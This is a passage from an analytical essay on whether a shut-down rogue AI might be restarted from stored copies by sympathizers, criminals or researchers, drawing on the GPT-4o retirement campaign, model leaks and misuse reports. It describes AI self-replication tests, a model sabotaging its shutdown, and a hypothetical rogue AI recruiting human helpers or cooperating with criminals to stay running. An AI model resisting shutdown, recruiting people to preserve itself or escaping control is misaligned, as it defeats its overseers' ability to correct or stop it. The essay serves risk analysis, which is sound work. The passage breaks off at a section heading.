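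It might be hard to know when that had happened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that are still running although an organisation believes it has decommissioned them. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, gives the example of an AI that rents its own computers, which would depend on a provider taking its money without knowing what it was. Gruetzemacher's paper doesn't explain how to detect such systems or verify that they are gone, although his advice to neutralize before relaxing containment depends on both.

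The most extreme way to be sure, which Gruetzemacher mentions but thinks unlikely, is to keep some containment measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and networks. Even that wouldn't deal with copies that people kept offline. The authorities also can't entirely separate the two kinds of work, because if a person restarts one copy, there is a running population again, and any other copy it can find and reach becomes its backup.

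### The points in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone would be willing to restart a copy. The curse predicts a restart when enough holders are able to act and judge the matter independently, but it doesn't specify how many such holders there would be. Someone who thinks stored copies matter little can accept the mathematics and still expect nearly everyone with the money and skill for a restart to prefer a newer model with no criminal history. Sympathizers, people hoping for profit, researchers, and users who don't know what they are loading also have very different motives, so one group's lack of interest would be weak evidence about the others.

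Whether machines would restart a stored copy depends on their abilities and goals, and there is more evidence about their abilities. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which several models broke into other computers on a test network and copied themselves there. The models were instructed to do this and exploited weaknesses the researchers had planted. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in the article, thinks a company would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network each time a model copied itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that a population of replicating agents would have no single off switch, but acknowledges that current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate.

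An AI might also have no interest in its copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that an AI whose goals concern only its own instance would not care whether a copy succeeded. But the paper also cites shutdown tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt told them that the machine held the only copy of them, which the paper takes to suggest that some models extend their self-interest to copies. That is possible, but the added sentence also told the models that they would never run again, which might have increased resistance by itself. Resisting shutdown is also very different from looking for an old backup and starting it.

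Even if some people or machines would restart a copy, how often they would do so is still an open question. The claim that someone will eventually do it is consistent with both one restart in fifty years and ten in a single year. Arguments that a person will restart a copy tend to establish only that it will happen eventually, which is too vague to decide how much a government should spend on finding old drives.

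Finally, people disagree about whether one restart matters. Segerie thinks a sufficiently adaptable AI needs to persist in only one place to spread again. He puts the chance that such an AI would start an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%, though he doesn't expect this of the first models able to replicate. Sceptics answer that a rogue AI would operate at the margins of society, where it would have to keep evading detection while competing with AI companies that have far more computing power. *The Closing Window* also allows that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to do large-scale harm. Unlike Austin's rabbits, which could live on grass, a restarted model needs someone to keep supplying it with chips and electricity, unless it can earn or steal them.

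## Whether sympathizers would restart it

A sympathizer here means someone who wants the rogue AI running again for its own sake or for the sake of AI in general, not for money or out of curiosity. Sympathizers might not accept a published model of equal ability as a substitute, and the harm the AI had done might not deter them. Some people become attached to a particular model, some believe that an AI is a being with a claim to exist, and some think that AI should succeed humanity. The evidence on all three motives concerns ordinary chatbots, robots or future AI in general. It shows a great deal of sympathy and a fair amount of work to preserve chatbot personalities, but includes no documented case of a sympathizer starting a stored copy of a model that the authorities had shut down.

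### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest show of attachment to an AI model so far concerned GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users began protesting under the hashtag #keep4o within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the model back as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks.

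This reversal is the closest case on record to sympathizers restarting an AI, though the users did it by persuading OpenAI, which held the weights, to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The developer of a rogue AI would face much stronger pressure to keep it off, both from governments and from its own lawyers.

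OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and this time did not reverse the decision. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day by then (Small, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'*, 2026), but more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. Thousands joined an invitation-only forum for its admirers (Futurism, *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model*). Fans in China, where ChatGPT is blocked, wrote to OpenAI's investors (The Hans India, *Users mourn the loss of their 'romantic' companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*). The campaign was still going eight months later, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, or QbitAI (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026).

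The campaigners' demands are more informative than their numbers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. Only 976 posts, or 3.5%, contained requests for long-term preservation, published weights or some other way to use the model independently. These shares are rough, because a language model sorted the posts and Wu has not yet finished checking its reliability. The study also ends less than seven weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, and interest in the weights may have grown since.

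Much of the campaign was therefore a dispute between customers and a company. In *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accuses OpenAI of breaking promises and giving too little notice. That kind of anger would have no obvious counterpart after the takedown of a rogue AI, since few people would have been its paying customers. The exception would be an AI that had escaped from a popular commercial service, whose users might feel that the authorities had taken away something they relied on.

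A minority did want the weights. *Save GPT-4o* (February 2026), a petition, asks OpenAI to publish them and cites Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its own retired models. An earlier petition to open-source the model had about 1,000 signatures when its organisers posted the update *999*, compared with the 21,000 for keeping the service. In October 2026 a long-standing campaigner proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o as an archive. According to 量子位, he asked only for the finished model, without the training data or internal tools, and complained that OpenAI considered it too old to offer but too valuable to give away. People who make such requests would probably download the weights if they could. It is less clear whether they would run the model, because few of them own a machine powerful enough for one that size.

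### Rebuilding a companion without the weights

Some users tried to recreate GPT-4o themselves. *How I fine-tuned my own AI companion from scratch* describes how one user trained Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on 16,050 conversations to behave like Luca, a companion that had run on GPT-4o. The user says Luca "came back 100%", though someone who badly wants a companion back is not a neutral judge. At 4-bit precision, a model with 31 billion parameters takes up 15.5 GB, so it fits on one gaming graphics card.

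Others found easier ways to replace GPT-4o. Futurism's *As OpenAI Pulls Down the Controversial GPT-4o* describes just4o.chat, a service for people who miss the model. They can import their saved memories from ChatGPT and tick a box labelled "ChatGPT Clone". Users also traded advice on making rival chatbots imitate GPT-4o's style. In *Reconstructing GPT-4o-like Assistant*, on a Hugging Face forum, Giorgi asked whether a model with 7 billion parameters would be enough. Someone guessed in reply that a full reconstruction would need more than 1 trillion, and then outlined a modest version.

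Something similar happened in China when at least two large platforms removed user-made companion characters on 15 July 2026, the day new rules on humanlike AI took effect. 姜 (2026) reports in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* that some users exported more than a million characters of chat history and loaded it into programs on their own computers. Others refused to try because they thought even a successful move would not give them the same companion.

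None of these people had the weights of the model they missed. They used transcripts to make a different model imitate it. Admirers of a rogue AI could do the same with any open-weight model, for far less than it would cost to run a large stored copy. The imitation would speak like the rogue AI but lack its abilities and probably some of its dispositions. People who miss a personality would have much less reason to look for the real weights if they had a convincing imitation.

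Not everyone would accept an imitation, however. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said that no alternative was equivalent. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that developers could still reach the model through the API, a paid service that connects other people's programs to OpenAI's models. But many fans thought this version was a poor replacement for the one they had talked to. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says API access will end on 14 January 2027. People this particular about versions might also reject a stored copy if it came from an early backup or lacked the notes that recorded their conversations.

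### Belief that the AI has a claim to exist

People with no personal tie to an AI may still want it to run because they think that shutting it down wrongs it. Surveys suggest that the underlying belief is fairly common. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. In 2023, one in five respondents believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have feelings or experiences, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Many people evidently think that such a system would deserve consideration but that nobody should make one.

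Concern for AI also ranks low among people's moral concerns. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Most respondents also thought such systems should behave ethically and be accountable for their actions. People with these views could believe a rogue AI has rights and still want it confined, as they do with human prisoners.

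Surveys record opinions about hypothetical systems, but Horstmann, a social psychologist, and her colleagues observed what people did with a real robot. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 89 people each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter in another room secretly controlled. They planned a week's activities with it and answered its questions about their preferences, such as pizza or pasta. They then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the experimenter had the robot plead to stay on and say that it was scared.

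Four participants were excluded because of technical faults. Of the 43 remaining participants who heard the plea, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 (2%) who heard no plea. Those who switched it off took 10 seconds on average after a plea and about 5 without one. How friendly the robot had been beforehand did not significantly affect the choice. Some participants said they had felt sorry for the robot or had not wanted to act against its will, while others had been curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

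The plea clearly had an effect, but the experiment is a poor guide to restarts. Nearly all the participants were students, and the robot had hurt nobody. Participants could leave it on by doing nothing, whereas restarting a stored copy is difficult and expensive. Even so, 70% of those who heard the plea tried to switch the robot off. Horstmann and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which every participant obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. A stored copy cannot speak, so it could not make such a plea.

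Moral belief may also give people less reason to run a copy than to keep one. Someone who thinks deleting an AI is like killing it can prevent that by storing the file, and may feel no duty to do more. This is roughly what the petitioners admired in Anthropic's promise. Storage would not satisfy someone who sees it as a kind of imprisonment, and people do talk about AI in those terms.

### People who helped a chatbot

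Some users have acted on a chatbot's behalf. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) gives the most detailed account, based on a manual review of hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts. It describes users who came to believe, mostly while talking to GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, that they had "awakened" a personality in the chatbot. Many then largely stopped posting about their earlier interests and took up projects for it. They wrote manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and published "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out similar personalities in other people's chatbots. When Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, about half worked.

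People do preserve AI personalities for moral reasons. The projects most relevant to stored copies are what Lopez calls "spores", files that describe one particular personality in enough detail for it to reappear in a new chat or on another company's model. Users shared guides to making them. Most kept their spores private, but some spread them as widely as they could. Though alarmed by much of this, Lopez archives spores that other people send in, and would like to restart them together in a community if funding became available.

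Spores are text, however, and anyone with a free chatbot account can use one. Making and posting one takes an evening, which is little evidence that the same person would rent an eight-chip server for a month. Lopez also gives no counts, so it's unclear whether the pattern involves hundreds of committed people or many thousands.

Readers of the post disagreed about what drives these users. Lopez compares the personalities to parasites because they seem to spread at the user's expense by feeding false beliefs, and *Persona Parasitology* examines what that comparison predicts. One commenter replied that the users sound more like people giving humanitarian aid to beings they believe are suffering, which would be misguided altruism. Lopez agreed that altruism plays a part but thought the chatbots had also given users an inflated sense of their own importance. The disagreement matters for predicting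 restarts because, if users act on a belief, evidence that the belief is false can stop them.

This seems to have happened to James, a technology worker in New York State whom Gold describes in a CNN report, *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* (2025). James became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and set out to "free the digital God from its prison". He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement and told his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. ChatGPT told him what to buy and gave him commands to copy. After nine weeks, he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had had a very similar experience, and by the end he realised that he needed help.

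James is the closest to a willing restarter in these accounts. He put money and weeks of work into his project and hid it from his family. The system he built was nothing like ChatGPT, because he did not have its weights and his computer could not have run them. His budget would not have kept a large stored copy running for long either. With $1,000, he could have rented a server with eight H200 chips for between 11 and 32 hours. The same amount would have rented a gaming card able to run a small model for at least five months.

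### AI as humanity's successor

A few well-known thinkers believe AI should eventually take over from people. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2023 talk "AI Succession" that the handover is inevitable and people should prepare for it instead of fearing it. The writer Daniel Faggella argues for creating a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it determine the future.

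These arguments are about the long-term future, and none of them is a case for running a system that has already harmed people. Faggella's position counts against restarting one, because he holds that an AI must meet a moral standard before it deserves to succeed humanity. Sutton's position gives no particular reason to restart one either. If more capable AI is coming anyway, a copy of an old model that the authorities managed to shut down adds very little, and a believer with technical skill could do more for succession by working at an AI company.

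Some of the users Lopez studied shared documents that the chatbots had helped write, which described the need for a successor to present civilisation and gave protocols for bringing it about. Lopez found these plans silly and written with little concern for realism. Similarly, the wider public record on succession consists of talks, essays and manifestos, and includes no attempt to restart anything.

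The AI's record would nonetheless do the least to deter people who want AI to succeed humans. A person who misses a kind companion may recoil on learning what it did, and a person who wants to rescue an innocent being may change their mind on learning that it isn't innocent. Someone who expects and welcomes the end of human control may see the harm as a regrettable part of the transition. There are probably very few such people, but just one with the weights and a suitable machine could restart the AI.

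### Recruiting helpers before a takedown

The AI can only persuade people before it is taken down, when it may be talking to millions of them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, AI out-persuaded champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much real money in donations as professional canvassers did.

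An AI that triples the response to a request for money may be much less persuasive when it asks people to hide a copy and later pay to run it, because that takes repeated risky decisions rather than one small one. But it could ask far more often than any canvasser, and it might need only a few people to agree. A rogue AI could also give the helpers it recruited a complete copy, its notes and some cryptocurrency. Such a helper would already have a surviving copy and want to run it, which would meet three of the six conditions for a restart. If each condition otherwise had a 50% chance, making those three certain would raise the overall probability from 1.6% to 12.5%.

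The takedown would stop the AI from persuading people any further, and several of the chatbot cases suggest that this matters. Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether their discoveries were real, and it reassured him each time. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he came to believe their mathematics had made the chatbot sentient. He began to doubt this after he put his ideas to Google's Gemini. Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably in August 2025 and thinks that OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o that month was the likely cause.

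Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a rogue AI recruited 100 helpers and, once it was gone, half of those remaining lost interest every three months. About six would be left after a year. The GPT-4o campaign suggests that the decline could be slower, since people posted less after the retirement but were still protesting in October. Those campaigners encouraged one another, and a rogue AI's helpers might too, if they dared to meet. A helper could also load a description of the rogue AI into a commercial chatbot and get reassurance from that, since Lopez found that most large models would keep the personality going once a user was committed.

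Nobody knows whether a model would recruit people to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safely several GPT models respond to users in distress, cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal. This can happen without any plan, because people fight to keep what they like. Lopez considers whether chatbots were deliberately building a following for some future AI, but thinks the behaviour more likely emerged without malice. A capable rogue AI might deliberately win supporters, as GPT-4o apparently did by accident, and it could learn from the GPT-4o campaign.

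### From sympathy to a restart

Affection for a friendly chatbot is weak evidence that people would run a system known to have done serious harm. But some users stayed attached to GPT-4o despite known or alleged harm. By the time OpenAI retired the model, the company faced nearly a dozen lawsuits alleging that heavy use had driven people into delusions and in some cases to suicide. As Futurism reports, some fans offered to sign more waivers if OpenAI would keep it, and just4o.chat's terms of service have users accept risks that include psychological manipulation and addiction.

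But these users were accepting a risk to themselves, and many doubted that it applied to them. A rogue AI would have harmed other people, perhaps on a large scale, and anyone who restarted it would be risking prison as well as their own wellbeing. Some would refuse to believe the official account. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users in 2025 at 190 million, so if just 0.1% of the users of a model that popular thought the authorities had framed it, that would be 190,000 people.

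Very few sympathizers would have the weights. Nobody in the GPT-4o campaign did, so the campaign is not evidence of what such people would do with a copy. If a rogue AI's weights were circulating on file-sharing networks, that obstacle would largely disappear and the main one would be hardware, which a group could afford more easily than an individual like James. A month's rent for a server able to run GLM-5.2 would come to between $1 and $3 each if split among the 21,000 people who signed the GPT-4o petition. But a public collection to restart a rogue AI would attract the police almost immediately, and a secret one would reach far fewer donors.

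Sympathizers therefore seem more likely to store copies of the AI than to run them. Storing a copy requires a drive and a little secrecy, has no ongoing expense, and is enough for anyone who mainly wants to preserve the AI. The authorities would find these copies harder to remove than forgotten backups, because their owners would be hiding them. Each copy would also remain available to someone with different motives, such as an heir, a thief or a friend with a better computer.

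Sympathizers who did run a copy would run it in different ways. Someone who missed a companion would mainly want to talk to it, and a chat program with a record of past conversations would be enough. Without tools, the AI could act only by persuading that person to do things for it. Someone who believed they were freeing a prisoner would be more inclined to give it internet access and money and let it act as it chose. This second kind of sympathizer is probably much rarer. The most likely source is the AI's own recruiting before the takedown, because a helper recruited then could already have a copy, instructions and a reason to distrust what the authorities said about the AI.

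## Whether anyone would restart it for profit

A scavenger, someone who finds a rogue AI's weights and wants to make money from them, could keep a copy running for years if it earned more than it cost to run, whereas a sympathizer would have to keep paying out of their own pocket. The scavenger might use the copy as a capable model without fees or refusals, sell access to it, or commit crimes with it. Whether they would bother depends mostly on what else they could get for the same money.

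Freedom from fees and refusals is the weakest attraction, because people already give away models that offer both. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, describes a members-only file-sharing site of the same name that stores open-weight models. On 30 November 2026, its public catalogue had 33 entries, including 23 models that someone had altered to stop refusing requests. The 33 entries total about 936 GB, less than the 16-bit version of GLM-5.2 alone, so the typical entry would run on a well-equipped home computer. The originals were still free to download from Hugging Face.

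A rogue copy might be worse in this respect, because a model can escape its developer's control and still refuse to write a phishing email if its training to refuse such requests has held.

### Three leaks of ordinary models

People have used leaked weights to make money. On 3 October 2022 NovelAI, a subscription service, launched an image generator that specialised in anime. Three days later hackers broke into the company's server and released the model and its training code. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) describes how the files and tutorials for using them quickly spread across Chinese social media. The paper uses the leak to study a leading Chinese platform where customers commission pictures from freelance artists. It draws on 197,068 order records to compare orders for anime characters, which the leaked model could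 draw, with orders for wallpapers, which it could not.

They report that the leak lowered the average price of the anime pictures by 64% and raised the number of orders by 121% and revenue by 56%. These can't all be ordinary percentages, since 36% of the old price times 221% of the old orders would mean a fall in revenue. The figures are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, which would mean that the price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. Artists who had joined the platform before the leak won 97% of the orders after it. The money went to people who already had customers and could now work faster, and the growth came mainly from cheap personal orders.

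NovelAI's owner, Anlatan (2022), asked GitHub that November to remove a repository that linked to the leaked files, along with 23 copies of it. Anlatan complained that it had already caught the same user once. By then the files had become part of other people's software. Genius-Society's *NovelAI Mirror*, a Chinese page that hosts a copy, states that many packages for generating images at home were built around the leaked model. In *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion on Hugging Face, users accused the publisher of another popular anime model of building it from the leak. In August 2024, less than two years after the theft, NovelAI itself published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use, according to the file history in its *nai-anime-v1-full*.

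Meta's language model LLaMA leaked even though Meta was already sharing it with approved researchers. The company began offering it on 24 February 2023, and a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Users soon put it on GitHub and Hugging Face. CyberScoop reports that someone asked Meta to add the unofficial link to its GitHub page. 4chan members claimed to be running the model on their own machines, according to Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The claim is believable because the smallest version had 7 billion parameters and took up about 14 GB. Meta responded with copyright complaints, and GitHub acted against a whole network of 403 repositories after Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). The file-sharing links, however, did not depend on GitHub.

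The French company Mistral reacted much more calmly to a leak in January 2024. A user named Miqu Dev uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reports that in early tests by users, the model matched or beat Mistral's best published model most of the time. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. He didn't ask for the upload to be removed. According to VentureBeat, he suggested in a comment on the page that the uploader might consider giving credit.

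Each of these models offered something that people couldn't easily get for free at the time, and people copied it within days. The owners removed some links but never got the files back. A capable model on a file-sharing network would therefore probably find users. These cases are weaker evidence about a rogue AI, because none of the three models had hurt anyone, their owners were only protecting a business, and some versions ran on equipment that hobbyists own. If NovelAI's model had needed an eight-chip server, few freelance artists could have used it to draw pictures for low-paying customers.

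### Thefts in 2025 and 2026

No comparable leak of weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026, but thieves have taken other things from AI companies. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that in May 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP offered about 450 of Mistral's source-code repositories for roughly $25,000 and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed that the files were genuine. The files totaled about 5 GB, which is far too small to include the weights of a large model.

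The asking price is modest, about the lowest monthly rent for a server that can run GLM-5.2. Stolen files are hard to sell at a high price because the buyer can't stop the thief from selling them again or giving them away. Someone selling a rogue AI's weights would have the same problem, and no one would need to buy the weights if they were already on a file-sharing network.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming harness (OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026)). Futurism's *Rules For Thee* reports that the leak included no weights. Anthropic had GitHub take down more than 8,000 copies and adaptations, but a programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*.

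Some criminals profited from the leak without running the code. WatchGuard's *Claude Code’s Accidental Source Leak Shows How Fast Attackers Exploit Curiosity* describes how, within hours, attackers were using the leak as bait to get curious people to download malware. A notorious rogue AI would probably attract the same fraud, which is a much easier way to make money from the AI's fame than restarting it because the fraudster doesn't need a real copy.

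People who want a restricted model have also found ways to use it without its weights. In April 2026 a few members of a private online chat group got access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because it thought the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had a login, and Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from details in an earlier leak. They used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites (The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*). Anthropic has also accused Chinese companies of using networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities, which would give them some of the commercial value of having its weights.

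### What criminals use now

Criminals seem to prefer stealing access to a company's models rather than running a large model of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and describes a market in stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a company's models and charge the key owner's account. Thieves find keys that customers have accidentally exposed or take them from computers they have broken into. Brokers sell the keys, and dishonest resellers use up one key after another.

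An attacker can resell a stolen key or use it to run a model at somebody else's expense, and the activity then appears to come from the key's owner. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against political parties and media. A stored copy would spare such people the expense of running a model only if they had free hardware, and it wouldn't make their activity appear to come from someone else.

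Some resellers don't sell what they advertise. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their login details. A seller like this chooses a model by cost, and can use a published model or a stolen key as long as the customers don't notice.

It is much less clear how many sellers of "unrestricted" chatbots run models on their own machines. ThreatCluster's *Rise in AI Model Theft and Misuse by Threat Actors* summarises a February 2026 Google report, which found that the underground market for AI tools is growing more sophisticated, but that alone doesn't show whose models the tools use. Anthropic's report is good evidence that stolen access is common. But Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so criminals who run an open-weight model in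 private would hardly appear in the report, which makes it poor evidence that private models are rare.

### Rent against access

Suppose a criminal wants a model the size of GLM-5.2 and has no machine for it. Running the stored copy on a rented eight-chip server would cost $22,000 to $62,000 a month. Alternatively, they could pay a company that hosts GLM-5.2 for many customers and charges by the token. Assume, for illustration, that it charges $2 per million tokens, averaged over the text the model reads and writes. The volume at which the two options cost the same is

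break-even volume = monthly rent ÷ price per token

At these prices, the server becomes the cheaper choice somewhere between 11 and 31 billion tokens a month. If a busy agent uses 20 million tokens a day (also an assumption), the criminal would need to keep between 18 and 52 agents working to reach that volume.

| Use in a month | Hosted GLM-5.2 at $2 per million tokens | Server for the stored copy |
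|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, 600 million tokens | $1,200 | $22,000–62,000 |
| 10 agents, 6 billion tokens | $12,000 | $22,000–62,000 |
| 50 agents, 30 billion tokens | $60,000 | $22,000–62,000, if one server can keep up |

The hosted model is cheaper for small users because the hosting company spreads the cost of its chips over all its customers, whereas a scavenger pays for the whole server even when it is idle.

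Prices for stolen keys are harder to establish. If each key lasts three weeks, like the one the ShinyHunters associates used, a buyer needs about 1.4 keys a month, and the stored copy would be cheaper only if a key cost more than about $15,400. A key with a low spending limit would run out sooner, which would lower that figure, but criminals who steal their own keys pay nothing for them.

Very heavy users, people using a hijacked machine, and criminals who don't want a company to see their requests have reasons to run a model privately, but GLM-5.2 itself would serve them just as well. A rational scavenger would want the rogue copy only if it could do something that no available model can.

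### An ability nobody else sells

If the copy did have such an ability, the rent would matter much less. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report stole about 26 GB of data from a victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Set against sums like that, the value of a better model to a criminal is roughly

gain from the copy = (chance of a payout with the copy − chance with the best alternative) × size of the payout − extra cost

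With a payout of $1.5 million, the full amount demanded, the copy would cover a month's server rent if it raised the chance of a payout that month by between 1.5 and 4.1 percentage points. If victims pay a tenth of what the criminal asks, the copy has to add between 15 and 41 points, which would take a very large advantage. Renting the server for less time would reduce the increase needed. Anthropic describes break-ins that took two to three hours, and one day on the server costs between about $740 and $2,080.

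The same Russian-speaking hacker later sought such an advantage by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The hacker tried more than a dozen routes, and every attempt failed. Someone this determined would surely want the weights of an unreleased model if they turned up on a forgotten drive. But most of the criminals in the report managed without the best models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable families, Fable and Mythos.

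*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, examines what the ability to develop "elite exploits" might be worth to attackers. These are ways into widely used software that give an attacker extensive control without any action by the user. The most damaging worms (malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves) need such exploits, and very few people can develop them.

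In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Like a stored copy of a rogue AI, the published files did nothing by themselves, but they gave whoever picked them up an ability that had been very scarce.

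In a survey between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) to imagine that a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could use AI to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti's own risk model, which counts only the first major attack, gives a smaller increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

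Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to launch a worm and how capable mid-level criminals are. The study treats its results as order-of-magnitude estimates. It also assumes that anyone can download the AI and use it without safeguards, so the figures would overstate the danger from a copy that only one or two people had.

The cost would rule out still more people. Three months on an eight-chip server would cost a lone hacker about $67,000 to $187,000. If only one in four such hackers succeeded, the average cost per success would be about $270,000 to $750,000, or less if several hackers shared a server. Most individuals could not afford that, but a successful criminal gang could.

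A person who releases a worm also doesn't make money from the damage it does. Halstead and Righetti report that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, but that states carried out the recent major attacks. They expect that many people would try again if AI made it easier. A scavenger interested only in money would probably do better to use an exploit quietly against a few rich victims, which would cause less damage than a worm and attract less police attention.

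The copy's advantage might not last long either. Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and superforecasters on when AI would reach the level they describe. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Claude Mythos, and cannot rule out that an openly available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already reach that level. Since published models keep catching up with a stored copy, the profit motive is strongest in the first months after a takedown, when investigators are also looking hardest.

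### A tool with aims of its own

A scavenger with a superior copy would still have to get it to work for them, and most would give up on one that kept straying from its task. But a copy whose goals include staying in operation might do its job well, because an owner who is making money will keep paying for the server. A copy that cooperates for this reason would look much like an obedient one.

Criminals are also unlikely to watch it closely. In the most automated operations that Anthropic describes, groups of AI agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with very little supervision. The people in charge still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results, but they often didn't understand the networks their agents were in. A rogue copy in that position would hold stolen passwords and have access to other people's systems, and the criminals would check few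 of its actions.

Even a scavenger who knew the danger might accept it. Suppose a copy brings in $100,000 a month and costs $40,000 to run, and that each month there is a 5% chance that it does something that costs its owner $500,000, through theft, exposure or arrest. The expected loss is $25,000 a month, so the owner still makes $35,000 a month on average. Because this calculation leaves out harm to anyone else, a profit-seeker could keep running a copy that a well-meaning person would have switched off, and use its earnings to cover the running costs.

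Others would take the risk without knowing it. Someone who obtains a capable model under an unfamiliar name may not know where it came from, and if they sell access to it, their customers will know even less. Customers of the fake Claude service gave their work and login details to a model they had not chosen. A rogue copy behind such a service could reach hundreds of people's files and accounts, even though only the seller had started it.

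## Whether researchers, hobbyists or unwitting users would restart it

After a takedown, investigators would probably be the first to run the rogue AI again. The developer and the government would want to know why it had acted as it did and whether other models had the same fault, and they couldn't find out by reading the file. They would also have good reason to keep it contained. Other people might run a copy without containing it, because an AI that nobody controls intrigues them or because they don't know what they have downloaded.

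### Why researchers would have to run it

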